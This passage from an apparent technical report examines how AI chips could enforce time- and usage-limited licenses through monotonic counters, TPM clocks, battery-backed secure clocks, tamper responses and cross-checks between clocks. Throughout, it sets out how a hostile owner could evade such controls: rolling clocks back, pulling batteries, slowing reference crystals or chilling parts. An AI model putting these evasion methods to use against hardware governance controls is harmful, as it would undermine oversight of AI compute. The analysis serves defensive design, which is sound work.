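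Matetic and colleagues found that incrementing one of these counters took 80 to 250 milliseconds, depending on the computer model, and that the memory became unusable after 1.05 million writes. A program that saved its state every 250 milliseconds would wear it out in about three days, and one that saved every minute would do so in two years. Others found similar speeds. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) measured an average of 60 milliseconds per increment on Windows, and *Trust Management as a Service* reached 13 increments a second. *SvTPM* (2019), which used the counters to protect a software version of a TPM, reported a limit of 256 counters.

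Intel later withdrew the service. *CRISP* describes it as impractical because of its performance and usage limits, which could explain the withdrawal, though that explanation is not Intel's. Those limits would hardly affect licensing. At one save an hour, 1.05 million writes last about 120 years, and a delay of a quarter of a second per hour is negligible.

Matetic and colleagues also found problems that are more serious for licensing. The counters were in a flash chip that also held the BIOS, the firmware that starts a PC. The researchers considered this a security concern because the flash is a passive component outside the processor. Reinstalling Intel's software or removing the BIOS battery deleted all the counters. After a reinstallation, the software had to contact an Intel server before the service would work again, which an isolated machine could not do. A licensing chip that replaced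 a missing counter with a new one at zero would accept every old license again, so it should halt instead.

Their own proposal, ROTE, has a group of machines remember one another's counters. When an enclave saves its state, it sends the new count to the other machines, and after a restart it asks them for the latest value. Suppose *f* machines may be compromised and *u* may be unreachable. The group then needs

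*n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1

machines. Every save and every later query must reach *n* − *u* of them, and any two sets of that size have at least *f* + 1 machines in common. At least one machine in the overlap is therefore honest and knows the latest count. To tolerate one compromised and one unreachable machine, the group needs four. An update added only 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network, and since the counts stay in working memory, they cause no wear.

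Matetic and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can break ROTE by resetting the entire group of machines to its initial state. This would be hard for someone attacking machines spread across several data centers, but the owner of an isolated cluster, even one with thousands of AI chips, can do it by switching off the building's power. *Trust Management as a Service* also reports that ROTE's protection is considered less robust than that of counters built into the platform. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) cites three later counter services for the cloud, ADAM-CS, Nimble and VMCaaS. For licensing, any such service would need machines that the owner does not control, and an isolated cluster has none.

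### The clock in a Trusted Platform Module

TPMs already keep a running total of time through power cuts. They follow the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), a specification from an industry consortium that still maintains it. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists a new version from March 2026. The time information in a TPM consists of five values, which the manual page tpm2-tools' *tpm2_readclock(1)* explains:

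- *Time* is the number of milliseconds since the TPM last received power.
- *Clock* is the total powered-on time in milliseconds since somebody last cleared the TPM.
- The reset count is the number of full resets since the TPM was last clear of old data.
- The restart count covers milder interruptions since the last reset, such as a shutdown in which the TPM saved its working state.
- The *safe* flag is "yes" if the TPM has never reported a higher value of Clock than the present one.

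Clock stops while the TPM has no power, so it can meter powered-on time but cannot tell the date.

The TPM keeps Clock in working memory and saves it to permanent memory at fixed intervals. A copy of Android's TPM code at Linaro, a software organization, sets the interval to a power of two in milliseconds. A header file in iPXE, a program for starting computers over a network, sets the exponent to 12, which gives an interval of 4,096 milliseconds (about 4.1 seconds). A TPM that ran continuously with this setting would save Clock 38.5 million times in five years. Memory with the endurance of the TPM counters described earlier could handle that many writes only by spreading them over many cells. Otherwise, the manufacturer would have to choose a longer interval.

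If the power fails between saves, Clock resumes from the last saved value and may repeat up to one save interval of time it had already counted. The TPM code in Android therefore sets the safe flag to "no" after any shutdown that was not orderly. The flag returns to "yes" once Clock passes its next save.

A licensing chip could solve the checkpoint problem by not computing until this flag reads "yes". An owner who cut the power just before a save would gain up to 4.1 seconds of uncounted use. After the restart, the chip would sit idle for 4.1 seconds while Clock kept running, which would cancel the gain.

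An administrator can move Clock forward but not back. Arch Linux's manual page *tpm2_setclock(1)* describes the command for this, which needs authorization from the TPM's owner or the platform. The code in Android rejects any new value that is lower than the current one or above a fixed limit of about 585 million years. The limit prevents anyone from setting Clock to its highest possible value, where it could no longer rise. If a license depended on Clock, an owner who moved it forward would only make the license end sooner.

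The TPM also includes Clock, both counts and the safe flag in each signed report about its state. According to the Trusted Computing Group, anyone who compares two reports signed with the same key can tell how many times the TPM reset or restarted between them. The person requesting a report can add a nonce to make sure it is new. An issuer could request a report at every renewal and would notice if a chip had lost power 700 times in a month. If the chip is offline, the issuer would discover the attack only afterward, but could then refuse the next license.

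The TPM's main shortcoming as a license meter is that its owner can clear it, for example before selling the computer. Clearing resets Clock and the reset count to zero. This is sensible for a device meant to serve its owner, but a licensing version would have to omit the clear function or require the issuer's permission to use it.

### Starting from zero at every power-on

Petrie's embedded off-switch does not need to save a count through power loss. His design puts thousands of small security blocks on the chip, each with its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the power comes on. To raise its allowance, a block needs a license signed for its own randomly generated nonce. It subtracts one for each operation it authorizes. At zero, it stops a small but essential piece of the chip's logic, such as a switch that directs data left or right.

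A power cut erases both the allowance and the nonce. The block then generates a new nonce, so restored memory contents and old licenses are useless to the owner. Petrie estimates the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier license at about 1 in 10^25, even with a million chips in use for five years. An owner also can't load licenses into chips and store the chips unplugged for later.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them in the circuit that checks signatures. On a chip the size of an H100, with 80 billion transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of the area. To run the chip without a license, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them.

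The design relies on the random number generator, because an owner who could make the generator repeat earlier outputs could reuse old licenses. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness and giving some blocks an antifuse counter in place of the generator. A nonce made from the block's identity number and the count would never repeat. This is the variant that needs 2,000 antifuse bits for daily licenses.

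Petrie also proposes a type of block that uses no cryptography, in case somebody breaks the signature method. The issuer and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and each license reveals up to 50 of them. Petrie assumes monthly licenses and about 100 licenses in five years, which would reveal at most half the bits. An attacker would then need roughly 2^25 guesses to forge a license, or about a year at one guess per second. This estimate holds only if the chip rarely restarts, because each power-on requires a new license. An owner who repeatedly switched the chip off and on could learn the secret bits much faster, so the issuer would need to limit license requests.

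Operating the chips would be harder for honest owners than with a saved count. Petrie estimates the nonces at about 10 kilobytes per chip, and he expects owners of isolated data centers to worry that the messages could leak secrets. A chip with 1,000 blocks would send 16 kilobytes, and one with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. If a million chips had 1,000 blocks each and every block needed two licenses a day, the issuer would have to sign 2 billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second.

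Power outages would be worse, because a chip that loses power also loses its remaining allowance. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, so that owners have time to restore communication if the network fails, but this doesn't help when the power fails. If a cluster of 100,000 isolated chips lost power for a second and a courier needed 12 hours each way to exchange nonces for licenses, the owner would lose 2.4 million chip-hours. Owners would therefore have a strong reason to install backup power.

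Backup power also gives a dishonest owner a way to save licenses for later. The allowance falls only when the chip performs operations, so a chip that is on but idle keeps all of it. An owner who expected the issuer to stop renewing licenses could leave licensed chips idle for months and then use them, unless the blocks also reduced the allowance as time passed.

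## Battery-backed clocks that run while the chip is off

A stored count survives a power cut but does not rise until power returns. To enforce a calendar expiry after two months in a warehouse, a chip needs a clock that keeps running while the chip is off. Ordinary computers use a quartz crystal, a small clock circuit and a coin-sized battery for this. The parts are cheap and accurate, but their makers assume that the owner wants the clock to be right.

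### How the clock keeps time

The crystal is a tiny quartz tuning fork that vibrates 32,768 times a second. That number is 2^15, so a chain of 15 circuits that each halve the frequency produces one pulse a second. Each pulse adds one to a small piece of memory called the seconds register. When the seconds reach 60, the count carries over into the minutes register, and other registers track the hours and date in the same way.

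Maxim Integrated's *DS3231* datasheet (2015) describes a battery-backed clock chip. A comparator monitors the main supply and switches the clock to its battery when that supply fails. On battery power the chip typically draws 0.84 microamps (µA, millionths of an ampere). If the oscillator stops, for instance because both supplies failed, a status bit called the oscillator stop flag changes to 1, so software can detect that the date may be wrong.

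A hostile owner could defeat this clock with a few commands. Software sets the time by writing new values into the registers over a two-wire connection, and the clock chip requires no password or signature. In the simplest form of clock rollback, an owner could set the date back by a month whenever a license was about to expire. A control bit also stops the oscillator whenever the clock chip switches to its battery. Maxim suggests this setting to save the battery while a product waits to be shipped, but it also lets an owner freeze the clock whenever the power is off. Freezing the clock sets the stop flag, but the owner can clear it with one more write.

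An attacker can also remove the battery. When power returns after a complete loss, the date resets to January 1, 2000, so any license issued today appears unexpired.

### What a secure clock adds

A secure real-time clock accepts a new time only in a message signed by a party the chip trusts. It records any loss of power in a flag that only such a message can clear. The clock circuit, crystal and battery all sit inside a boundary with tamper sensors, because an owner who can touch these parts can interfere with the clock without access to its registers. For example, Analog Devices, another maker of clock chips, points out that extra capacitance on the crystal's connections makes the clock run slow.

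O'Gara and colleagues suggest building the clock as a secure monotonic counter whose rate the chip continually corrects for temperature and pressure. If the sensors used for this correction give abnormal readings, the chip could delete the private keys it uses for licensing or identification.

Phone designers worked on a similar problem when phones began to play rented films. A patent filed in 2004, *Wireless device having a secure clock authentication method and apparatus*, describes a phone that keeps two times from one battery-backed counter. The user can change the displayed time but not the secure time, which the phone calculates as

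secure time = secure base + (counter − offset).

The base is the last trusted date and time, and the offset is the counter's value when that date arrived. When the user changes the displayed clock, the phone saves the current secure time as the new base and sets both the counter and the offset to zero, so the secure time stays the same.

The design is weakest when the backup battery dies, because the phone then resets both clocks to a default date. If the mobile network has not yet supplied the time, the first date the user enters sets the secure clock as well. A later time signal from the network would replace a false date on a phone, but an isolated AI chip would receive no such signal, so its owner could choose any date by letting the battery run down once.

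*Secure Time Functionality for a Wireless Device* (Shah and Cha, 2014) proposes a better response to power loss. The clock would sit next to a Trusted Platform Module, for example on a phone's SIM card, with a capacitor that stores enough charge to save the time in protected memory when the power fails. After a failure, the saved time gives the device a lower bound on the current time. The paper also suggests designing the card to stop working if somebody removes the crystal.

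### Moving the clock only forward

A chip that saves the latest time it has recorded can reject any earlier time. This blocks rollback even when the owner resends an old time message with a genuine signature. The saved time needs the same protection as a stored usage count. Rejecting earlier times does not prevent an owner from freezing the clock while the chip is off, so the battery is still necessary.

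A forward-only clock also makes mistakes hard to undo. Suppose the issuer's staff sign a time message that gives the year as 2036 instead of 2026. Every chip that accepts it will treat its current license as expired and reject the correct date for the next ten years, and the chip's owner can't fix the problem.

The chip could guard against this by requiring a second signer to confirm any jump of more than, say, a day past its own reading. Correcting ordinary drift never requires a jump that large. Large jumps would be normal after a battery failure, and each such jump would need the second signature.

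The issuer could also sign corrections that set a chip's clock back. Each correction should name one chip and contain that chip's nonce, so that the owner can't save it and use it again. Anyone who stole the correction key could roll clocks back, so corrections should require signatures from several parties and use a different key from the one for everyday licenses.

### How much ordinary drift matters

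A clock that is 20 ppm slow loses 1.7 seconds a day, or about 10.5 minutes a year. Temperature adds to this error. Microchip's *Temperature Tolerance* explains that tuning-fork crystals are usually cut to run at their nominal frequency at 25 °C and slow down above and below that temperature. Either heat or cold therefore helps an owner who wants a license to last longer.

A datasheet from CTS, a crystal manufacturer, gives the size of the effect. The change in frequency, in ppm, is

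Δ*f* = −0.034 × (*T* − 25)²,

where *T* is the crystal's temperature in degrees Celsius and 25 °C is the typical turnover point, at which the crystal runs fastest. The datasheet also allows a manufacturing error of up to 20 ppm in either direction. The table assumes that this error makes the clock slow as well.

| Crystal temperature | Slowdown from temperature | Total with 20 ppm error | Time lost over a 30-day license |
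| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 °C | 21.3 ppm | 41.3 ppm | 107 seconds |
| 25 °C | 0 ppm | 20.0 ppm | 52 seconds |
| 35 °C | 3.4 ppm | 23.4 ppm | 61 seconds |
| 45 °C | 13.6 ppm | 33.6 ppm | 87 seconds |
| 60 °C | 41.7 ppm | 61.7 ppm | 160 seconds |
| 85 °C | 122.4 ppm | 142.4 ppm | 369 seconds |

Air entering a server may be close to 25 °C, while a crystal on a circuit board near a hot AI chip could plausibly reach 45 or 60 °C. Even at 60 °C, the license expires less than three minutes late.

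These are typical values, and individual crystals vary. The least favorable combination in the datasheet has a turnover point of 20 °C, a steeper curve of −0.044 and 3 ppm of aging in the first year. At 85 °C such a crystal could run about 209 ppm slow, which adds nine minutes to a 30-day license.

A clock can correct much of the temperature error itself. The chip described in *DS3231* measures its temperature every 64 seconds and adjusts the capacitance on its crystal to compensate. Its error stays within 2 ppm from 0 to 40 °C and within 3.5 ppm up to 85 °C. Aging can add up to 5 ppm over ten years. NXP's *RTC Timekeeping Accuracy* (2026) introduces a new category of temperature-compensated clock chips.

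Licenses that last for days or months hardly need the extra accuracy of temperature compensation. An uncompensated crystal kept at 85 °C for five years, running 142 ppm slow and never corrected, would fall about six hours behind. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a secure processor block an AI chip unless its owner installs a firmware update regularly, for example every three months. A clock with an error of 20 ppm would enforce a 90-day deadline to within about two and a half minutes. Temperature compensation may still be worth having because it makes deliberate slowing easier to notice. The harder problems are keeping the owner from tampering with the clock and keeping the clock powered.

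### How long a battery lasts

Dividing a battery's capacity by the current the clock draws gives an estimate of how long the battery will last. In an example from Analog Devices' *Selecting a Backup Source for Real-Time Clocks*, a small 48 milliampere-hour (mAh) lithium cell lasts almost 11 years powering a clock that draws 0.5 µA. A larger coin cell holds about 220 mAh, which would supply 1 µA for 220,000 hours, or about 25 years, if the cell lost no charge by itself.

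Lithium cells typically lose less than 1 percent of their charge a year near room temperature. At 1 percent, the larger cell would lose 2.2 mAh a year on top of the 8.8 mAh the clock uses, and would last about 20 years. The battery supplies very little current while the chip has main power. Analog Devices' *Lithium Coin-Cell Batteries* (2002) describes ten years without system power as the typical specification. By comparison, O'Gara and colleagues assume a lifetime of about three years for current AI chips.

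Heat can shorten battery life drastically. Analog Devices' *Battery Life Calculator for RTCs* estimates self-discharge with an Arrhenius model, in which chemical reactions speed up exponentially with temperature. For one common 140 mAh cell, its figures imply that 1 percent of cells would fail after about 14 years at 60 °C, but after 15 months at 85 °C. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, that would mean a thousand dead batteries. A designer should therefore put the cell as far from the AI chip as the protected enclosure allows.

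The tamper sensors may also need much more current than the clock. If the sensors and clock together drew 20 µA, a 220 mAh cell would last about 15 months without main power. That would cover shipping and a long wait in storage, but an owner who kept chips in reserve would have to plug them in from time to time.

Lithium cells also complicate manufacturing. They cannot withstand the ovens that solder most components to a circuit board, so the manufacturer must solder them on afterward or fit them into a holder. A holder makes the battery easy to replace, but also makes it easy for a hostile owner to remove. Rechargeable nickel batteries lose 10 to 20 percent of their charge a month at room temperature, so they need more attention in storage. A large capacitor is easier to solder and ship, but it runs the clock for a much shorter time. A one-farad capacitor that starts at 3.3 volts could supply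 0.84 µA for about 14 days before it fell to the 2.3 volts the DS3231 needs, and leakage would shorten that time.

### When the battery dies or somebody removes it

After a complete loss of power, the chip can detect only that its clock stopped, not whether the battery failed naturally or the owner removed it. Resuming from the last saved time is the most convenient response for an honest owner, but it lets a dishonest owner extend the license by the entire time the power was off. All the other responses place some burden on honest owners.

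The chip could stay disabled until an authorized workshop replaces the battery and sets the clock. This would give the issuer a chance to inspect the hardware, but owners would have to track the battery in every spare chip, and each failure would take a chip out of use while it is shipped and repaired. A thousand failures in one cluster would be a serious loss even if the workshop could restore every chip. Similarly, some game consoles stopped playing purchased games after their clock batteries died.

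Asking for fresh time after a power loss is much cheaper, because nobody has to ship hardware or keep stored chips powered. The owner carries the chip's nonce to a trusted time source and brings back a signed answer. An isolated cluster has to wait for a courier, but it loses nothing permanently. However, the tamper sensors also lost power, so the owner could have opened the enclosure, altered the clock to run at half speed, and closed it again without being detected. The chip would then accept the correct date but count the next 30 days as 15.

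A chip can counter that attack by keeping its secret keys in memory that is erased when battery power is lost. O'Gara and colleagues describe deleting the key that the processor needs to start. The AI chip would then be useless until someone authorized loaded a new key, if the design allows this at all. A battery that failed in transit could therefore ruin a new chip before its owner used it. Even routine battery replacement would be risky, because a technician would have to connect the new battery before removing the old one.

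Some proposals go further and call for destroying the hardware. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* suggests applying a thin layer of nanothermite, which burns the chip when ignited, and using a powered circuit to prevent ignition. A complete power loss would then destroy the chip. This would strongly deter removing the battery, but it would also destroy a chip that an honest owner forgot in a storeroom until its battery ran out. It seems hard to justify for ordinary commercial chips.

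O'Gara and colleagues suggest several ways to prevent such accidents. The simplest is a battery inside the enclosure that keeps the protections running through reboots, shipping and storage. They also suggest supplying power throughout shipment, which they compare to refrigerated transport for frozen goods. Transport rules may make this harder, since Analog Devices notes that regulations limit lithium cells of this type on passenger aircraft.

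One proposal uses several layers of batteries to make maintenance safer. A large battery outside the security boundary normally supplies the power, and a smaller one inside takes over if someone disconnects the larger one. The inner battery triggers the tamper response only after a delay long enough for technicians to finish their work. An inner cell of 10 mAh could supply 20 µA for about three weeks. Capacitors would detect when the batteries were nearly empty and power a last response, even if a battery ran down faster than expected.

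The enclosure could also protect its contents without a battery. In the design O'Gara and colleagues describe, the enclosure serves as a physical unclonable function (PUF): the chip measures small manufacturing variations in it and derives an encryption key from them. If the owner drills into the enclosure while the power is off, the measurements change, the chip derives the wrong key, and it can no longer decrypt its secrets. A PUF doesn't measure time, but it makes it much safer for the chip to respond to a dead battery by only requesting the date, because an intact enclosure would show that nobody had reached the clock. This looks preferable to wiping keys after every power loss, if engineers can make such an enclosure work around a processor that gives off hundreds of watts of heat.

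### Security modules and payment terminals

Banks and payment companies already use hardware security modules (HSMs) that respond to a missing battery as they would to an attack. HSMs are tamper-resistant computers that store cryptographic keys and use them without revealing them. O'Gara and colleagues cite IBM's 4765, an HSM on a plug-in card, as a commercial example of deleting keys in response to tampering. Batteries keep the card's protections working from the time it leaves the factory, even when no computer is powering it. If the batteries run out, or someone removes them without connecting another power source, the card erases its secrets and becomes permanently unusable. Technicians therefore connect a temporary battery before replacing the old ones.

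Payment terminals use a similar approach on a far larger scale. The Payment Card Industry (PCI) Security Standards Council requires PIN-accepting terminals to erase sensitive data and stop working when they detect tampering. Terminals commonly store their encryption keys in battery-backed memory, and a small battery keeps the tamper sensors active while the terminal is unplugged. If that battery dies during long storage, the terminal usually loses its keys and reports tampering. The merchant then has to replace the terminal or send it to a facility that can load new keys.

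Both examples show that large organizations can tolerate batteries and strict tamper responses, but not that the same arrangement would withstand attacks by an AI chip's owner. A bank wants its HSM to stay intact because the keys inside protect its own business, and it will replace the batteries on schedule. The owner of a licensed chip may want to defeat the protections and can practice on many identical chips.

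Erasing the keys in a hardware security module defeats a thief who opens it to steal them, but a license evader wants the chip's computing power, which remains after the keys are gone. Key deletion stops the evader only if the chip cannot compute without the deleted key, so the designer has to build that dependence into the processor.

### Estimating a gap without a battery

Some devices, such as contactless payment cards and electronic passports, have no room for a battery and get power only from the reader. In *TARDIS* (2012), Rahmati and colleagues showed how such a device can roughly estimate how long it has been off. When the power fails, the cells in ordinary working memory lose their contents gradually, over a period that depends on the chip. The device fills part of its memory with a known pattern. At the next power-on, it counts how many cells have lost their contents, and a higher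 count means it was off for longer.

Rahmati and colleagues measured gaps from seconds to several hours, depending on the hardware. Adding a capacitor to slow the decay allowed longer measurements. They described their method as a coarse timer, similar to an hourglass, meant for tasks such as slowing a card's responses when a hostile reader queries it repeatedly. They named temperature and differences between chips as the main difficulties, so no single error figure applies to all devices.

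A capacitor can also serve as the timer. If it starts at voltage *V*₀ and discharges through resistance *R*, the elapsed time is

*t* = *RC* × ln(*V*₀ / *V*),

where *C* is its capacitance and *V* the voltage that remains. A capacitor of 100 microfarads discharging through 100 million ohms falls from 3 volts to 0.1 volts in about nine and a half hours. Below that, small measurement errors would make a large difference to the calculated time. To reach 90 days, the capacitor would have to be about 230 times larger. A capacitor of that size leaks through its own material, probably faster than it discharges through the resistor, and the leakage varies with age and temperature.

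An error in the resistance produces an equal percentage error in the time, and the owner can cause such errors by cooling the device in a freezer. As a rough rule, leakage in electronic parts halves with every 10 °C of cooling. A device calibrated at 25 °C and kept at −15 °C would leak charge at one sixteenth of the expected rate, so a gap of 16 hours would be measured as one hour. A temperature sensor could correct this only if it recorded the temperature throughout the gap, which would take power.

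Both kinds of timer can also measure only a limited time without power. Once every memory cell has lost its pattern or the capacitor is empty, the timer can't distinguish a week off from a year, so neither kind can replace a battery-backed clock for a chip stored in a warehouse.

They could still help with short outages. A chip might resume its license if its memory had only partly decayed, and request the current time if the memory had decayed completely. An isolated cluster would then not need new messages after a one-second power failure. The designer would have to set the cutoff for the coldest temperature the chip accepts, because an owner could otherwise use a freezer to stretch a one-hour limit into most of a day.

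## Slowing the clock, and how a chip can notice

A battery keeps a clock running in storage, and signed time messages keep the owner from setting it back. The owner can still try to make the clock run slow, which requires no forged message and leaves the date looking plausible. *SoK* calls this time warping. It cites an experiment in which researchers changed a crystal's frequency with a laser, and notes that such an attack leaves no digital traces.

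### Where a chip's clocks come from

Most clocks on a large chip derive from one reference signal, which a crystal oscillator on the circuit board supplies at, say, 25 MHz. A circuit called a phase-locked loop multiplies that frequency. It contains an adjustable oscillator, divides the oscillator's output by a number *N*, compares the result with the reference, and corrects the oscillator until the two match. Its output frequency is therefore

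*f*(out) = *N* × *f*(reference).

With *N* = 68, a 25 MHz reference produces 1.7 GHz. If the owner substitutes a 22.5 MHz signal, the loop's output drops to 1.53 GHz, and every counter driven by either signal runs 10 percent slow. The arithmetic units slow down too, but firmware usually sets *N*, and operators can often choose the frequency. Raising *N* to 76 would speed the arithmetic units up to 1.71 GHz, while a meter that counted the reference signal would still run 10 percent slow.

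A ring oscillator needs no crystal or outside signal. It consists of an odd number of inverters, gates that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, connected in a loop that can never settle. According to *A Review of Techniques for Ageing Detection and Monitoring on Embedded Systems* (2023), its frequency at a given temperature and voltage depends on the number of inverters and how long each takes to switch. For *n* inverters with a delay of *d* each, the frequency is

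*f* = 1 / (2*nd*),

so 101 inverters that each take 10 picoseconds oscillate at about 495 MHz. The owner can't easily replace a circuit inside the chip, but can change its delay through voltage and temperature.

Software can also tamper with the clock. A common design for RISC-V, an open processor standard, keeps time in a register called mtime. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) uses mtime to provide trusted time, but notes that any firmware at the highest privilege level can set it to any value. Less privileged programs read a copy they can't change, which is only as trustworthy as the original.

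| Clock | What sets its rate | How an owner might slow it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference signal | Crystal on the board | Replace the signal, or heat or cool the crystal |
| Phase-locked loop | Reference and multiplier | Slow the reference, or change firmware settings |
| Ring oscillator | Switching delay of its transistors | Change the supply voltage or temperature |
| Software-visible counter | One of the clocks above | Overwrite or rescale its value with privileged software |

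*SoK* recommends a counter that runs at a fixed rate, even when power-saving features change the chip's frequency, and that software cannot write to. This would remove the owner's option in the last row of the table, but it would not protect the reference signal.

### What a slow clock is worth

A clock that runs slow by a fraction *e* makes a license of length *L* last *L* / (1 − *e*). The owner gains *Le* / (1 − *e*) of extra time, which is close to *Le* when *e* is small but rises steeply as the clock nears a stop.

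| Slowdown | How long a 30-day license lasts |
| --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 30.3 days |
| 5 percent | 31.6 days |
| 10 percent | 33.3 days |
| 50 percent | 60 days |
| 90 percent | 300 days |
| Clock stopped | No limit |

These gains apply to licenses that limit time, not to cycle budgets counted on the clock that drives the arithmetic.

The gain accumulates across license renewals unless each renewal also corrects the clock. With 30-day licenses and a correction at every renewal, a 10 percent slowdown delays the final expiry by 3.3 days. If the chip instead adds each new license to the same slow count, twelve licenses last 400 days instead of 360, and the issuer's decision to stop takes effect 40 days late.

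A stopped clock makes the license permanent, and so does a replacement signal that the owner can slow at will. Another clock on the chip has to limit *e*. Even an inaccurate clock can do this, because an error of several percent extends a monthly license by only a day or two.

### Comparing two clocks inside the chip

Petrie's proposal to compare an AI chip's clocks does not specify which clocks to compare or how closely they should agree. The clocks have to be independent, because two phase-locked loops that share a reference will still agree no matter how slow that reference becomes. A crystal and a ring oscillator are a better pair because the owner has to slow them by different means.

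To compare them, the chip counts the cycles of one clock during a window timed by the other. *A Survey of Aging Monitors and Reconfiguration Techniques* (2020) describes a sensor that detects wear this way. In a window of 25,000 reference cycles, which lasts one millisecond at 25 MHz, the 495 MHz ring should complete 495,000 cycles. If the owner slows the reference by 10 percent, the window lasts 1.11 milliseconds and the count rises to 550,000. An error of one count is only 2 ppm, so counting is precise enough.

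The ring's own frequency is much less certain. Small manufacturing differences make each chip's ring run at a slightly different frequency. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025) adds that rings slow down as their transistors age, and that changes in temperature and supply voltage distort the readings unless the designer allows for them. The manufacturer could measure each ring at several temperatures and voltages and store the results on the chip, which could then use them with sensor data to correct later readings. A second ring that runs only during checks would age more slowly than one that runs all the time.

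A slow ring helps the owner because it makes the reference look faster than it is. If aging has slowed the ring by 3 percent, a reference that is also 3 percent slow matches it and passes the check. The owner can also try to slow the ring by lowering the supply voltage. That would slow any arithmetic units on the same supply, so the owner would give up some computing speed to extend the license. A voltage sensor could detect the change, provided its reference voltage comes from inside the chip.

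A stopped reference is easy to detect. The ring keeps running, so the chip can halt if the ring completes, say, a million cycles without a reference pulse. This works only while the chip has power.

### Choosing a tolerance for 100,000 chips

A tight tolerance catches small slowdowns but also halts chips that no one has tampered with. This tradeoff depends on how much the two clocks normally differ, which varies between designs. For illustration, suppose that after all corrections the difference is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 percent. If each chip in a cluster of 100,000 checks its clocks once an hour, the cluster makes 876 million checks a year. Assume also that the checks are independent and that a chip raises an alarm only when the reference appears slow.

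| Tolerance | False alarms in a year | 30-day license at that slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 percent | About 1.2 million | 30.9 days |
| 4 percent | About 28,000 | 31.3 days |
| 5 percent | About 250 | 31.6 days |
| 6 percent | About 1 | 31.9 days |

Raising the tolerance from 3 to 6 percent removes nearly all the false alarms and gives the owner at most one more day per license. The actual gain would be smaller, because random errors push some readings over the limit. At 6 percent, a chip slowed by 5 percent has a 16 percent chance of failing each check and a 98 percent chance of failing at least once in a day. The owner could slow the clock by only about 2.9 percent and still have even odds of passing all 720 checks in a 30-day license, which would gain 21 hours.

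Assuming independent errors is optimistic, because a ring that has aged or sits in a hot server will give a similar error hour after hour. At the other extreme, each chip would have a fixed error, with the same 1 percent spread across chips. With a 4 percent tolerance, about three chips in the cluster would then fail every check, and the manufacturer could recalibrate them. But repeated checks would no longer help catch an attack, and about 86 percent of chips slowed by 2.9 percent would pass every time. Real chips would fall between these two cases, so a manufacturer would need to measure a large sample over months before setting the tolerance.

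Petrie proposes that a failed check cancel the chip's current budget. With a 5 percent tolerance and an average loss of 15 days per alarm, the cluster would lose about 3,750 chip-days a year, or 0.01 percent of its capacity. The interruptions would be a bigger problem than the lost capacity, because an alarm would stop a chip somewhere in the cluster about every 35 hours, and a large training run can fail when one of its chips stops.

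The chip could wait for three failed checks in a row before acting. With a 3 percent tolerance, the cluster would then have about two false alarms a year, and three checks would catch a steady 5 percent slowdown 93 percent of the time. An owner who knew the schedule could restore the clock before every third check, so the checks should come at random times. The chip should also act immediately on any single reading over 6 percent.

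The chip could instead avoid alarms by keeping time with both clocks and ending the license when the faster one reaches the limit. The owner would then have to slow both clocks to extend the license. An honest owner whose faster clock ran 1 percent fast on average would lose about seven hours of a 30-day license. For most licenses this seems preferable to seizing a budget over a disputed measurement, although the chip would still need to halt if the two clocks differed greatly.

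### Memory refresh, fast links and neighboring chips

Some parts of a computer need correct timing to work at all, so a slowed clock might cause noticeable errors. Memory refresh depends on timing, but it is a poor test for slowdowns of around 10 percent. Memory cells leak charge, so the system normally has to rewrite every row within 64 milliseconds, or 32 when the memory is hot. A refresh timer that ran 10 percent slow would stretch 64 milliseconds to 71. Cool memory would probably keep working, because manufacturers set the schedule for the weakest cells at high temperatures, and most cells hold their data for much longer.

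High-speed links have much tighter limits. Most versions of PCI Express, the standard connection between a GPU and its host computer, allow a reference clock to be off by no more than 300 ppm, which would add only 13 minutes to a 30-day license. Many boards lower the frequency by up to 0.5 percent in a repeating pattern to reduce radio interference, but a check that allowed the full 0.5 percent would still limit the extra time to 3.6 hours.

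A link, however, only requires the clocks at its two ends to agree. Motherboards commonly send the same reference signal to the host and the GPU, so slowing that signal slows both equally. If the license meter has a separate crystal, the link can reveal that an owner has slowed the crystal alone, but not that the owner has slowed both the crystal and the link's clock by the same amount.

Comparing neighboring chips has the same limitation. If one chip in a cluster falls 5 percent behind the rest, its crystal is faulty or somebody has tampered with it. But if all the chips run from one slowed reference, or the owner has altered every board in the same way, their clocks will all be wrong but still agree to within a few ppm. Adding more chips doesn't help, because the same owner controls them all. The comparison is useful for finding defects and careless attacks.

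### Trusted time on a hostile computer

Researchers have spent years on the related problem of how a program inside an enclave can get the correct time when the computer's operator is hostile. They generally assume that the attacker controls the operating system and the network but cannot alter the processor. Many of their designs also assume that the enclave can reach an honest time server.

Intel SGX once offered enclaves a trusted time function. *SoK* explains that a hostile operating system could delay the function's answers, so a program might receive a genuine time that was already old. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) reports that the function has been deprecated since 2020. That left TimeSeal, a 2019 system meant to protect the function against delays, without the time source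 it depended on.

*Aurora* (2018) gave enclaves readings from several hardware timers and treated any backward movement as an attack. This detects clock rollback but not a steady slowdown. Fernandez and colleagues point out that somebody who controls all the source clocks can defeat the system by keeping them all moving forward. The owner of an AI chip may have that control.

T3E, from 2023, gets its time from a Trusted Platform Module. *TriHaRd* reports that getting a verified time stamp from one takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. T3E therefore lets a program use each time stamp a limited number of times before it must wait for a new one. If the operating system holds back time stamps, the program slows down, and its user is supposed to notice. Bettinger and colleagues object that the right number of uses depends on the program and the hardware, and that a program may have no active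 user to notice the slowdown.

That second objection matters less for licensing, because a chip that stalls whenever time stamps stop arriving already penalizes its owner. But Bettinger and colleagues also note that the module's owner can set its clock to run up to 32.5 percent fast or slow. At the slow limit, a 30-day license would last 44.4 days. A licensing version would have to remove that setting or give the issuer control of it.

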